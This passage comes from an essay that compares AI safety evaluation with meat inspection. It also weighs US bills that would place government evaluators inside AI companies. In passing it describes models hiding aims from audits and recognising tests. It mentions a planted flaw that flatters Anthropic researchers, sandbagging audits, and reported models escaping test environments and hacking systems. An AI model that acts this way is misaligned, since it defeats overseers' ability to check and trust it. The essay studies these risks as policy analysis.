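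Planted flaws may also be less realistic than added bacteria. The *Salmonella* that a technician adds to a sample is the same organism that makes people ill, but a flaw that researchers train into a model in a few hours may leave different traces from one that develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues thought planted flaws might be easier to find.

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that nobody can say how often AI tests miss hidden aims. Critics of meat inspection had a better test than the inspectors did, so they could show that a quarter or more of the chickens that passed carried *Salmonella*. Research on AI shows that a model with hidden aims could pass its tests, but it cannot show what share of the models that pass have such aims, or whether any do.

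Developers therefore rely on judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". Neither rating is based on a measurement like a count of contaminated birds.

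### Behaviour is what does the damage

The comparison is imperfect because a model does harm through its behaviour, whereas a carcass's appearance makes nobody ill. Appearance is at best a sign of a hazard, and for *Salmonella* it is hardly even that. If a model deceives a customer or breaks into a computer system, that act is itself the damage. A behavioural evaluation is therefore more like counting the people who fell ill after eating a chicken than like looking at the chicken. It measures the outcome directly, but only in the situations that the testers tried.

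This makes behavioural evidence much more valuable for assessing AI than sensory evidence is for detecting bacteria. Condemning chickens by sight removes *Salmonella* little better than condemning them at random, but a behavioural test that catches a model cheating has found a real fault, whatever the model's internals look like. An alarming pattern in the internals matters only if it could eventually lead to harmful behaviour or helps someone predict it.

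A good result is much harder to interpret. Relying on it means assuming that the model will behave in use as it did in the test. That assumption can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. Even with a model that cannot recognise tests, it can fail in situations too rare to have come up in testing. For example, one of the planted flaws in *AuditBench* was a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Testers who never claimed to work there would not find it, however many tests they ran.

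AI testers have one advantage over meat inspectors. Each chicken is different, so passing one is little evidence that the next is safe, but all copies of an AI model are the same. Testers can therefore try the model in a wide range of situations instead of checking each copy, although any flaw they miss will be in every copy.

### Who should look inside?

Weak behavioural tests are a reason to examine an AI system's internals and training, but they do not show whether the developer or the government should do it. Similarly, the fact that inspectors could not see *Salmonella* did not settle who should control it or how many inspectors to employ.

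Reformers used the limits of outward meat inspection to argue that companies should take more responsibility, while American legislators are using a similar worry about AI to argue for a larger government role. The law already put a government inspector on every slaughter line, whereas AI companies have mostly tested their own models.

The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November 2026. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text.

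*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, with two rival bills. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a dangerous one. Of the rival bills, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both rival bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. Separately, the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

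Developers are best placed to do the technical work because they hold the training records, can read the model's internals and know the model better than anyone else. The training records could be especially useful. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 percent depending on how the researchers had trained the model, so an auditor who knew the training method would know better how far to trust a clean result. But a developer loses money if a bad result delays a release, and if it writes its own tests it can choose easy ones, as some meat plants chose lenient limits for bacteria. An auditor the developer hires has a weaker form of the same conflict of interest.

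Government evaluators would be more independent, but moving into the company's offices would not by itself improve their tests. A model that recognises a developer's evaluation may recognise the government's too. The evaluators would gain most from access to internals, training records and logs of real use, together with the skill to interpret them. Even with these, today's tools would give them uncertain evidence. The auditors in the sandbagging study accused every sound model they examined, and a Secretary who blocked a release on such evidence would struggle to defend the decision. The law could reduce this difficulty by requiring the developer to show that a model is safe enough, rather than requiring the government to prove it dangerous.

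Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. A meat plant has to stop when an inspector refuses to inspect, but the evaluator that declined to judge an AI model had no such power under federal law. The SAFE AI Act would change this. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. By comparison, Anthropic alone released three new versions of its leading models in the ten weeks to 9 November.
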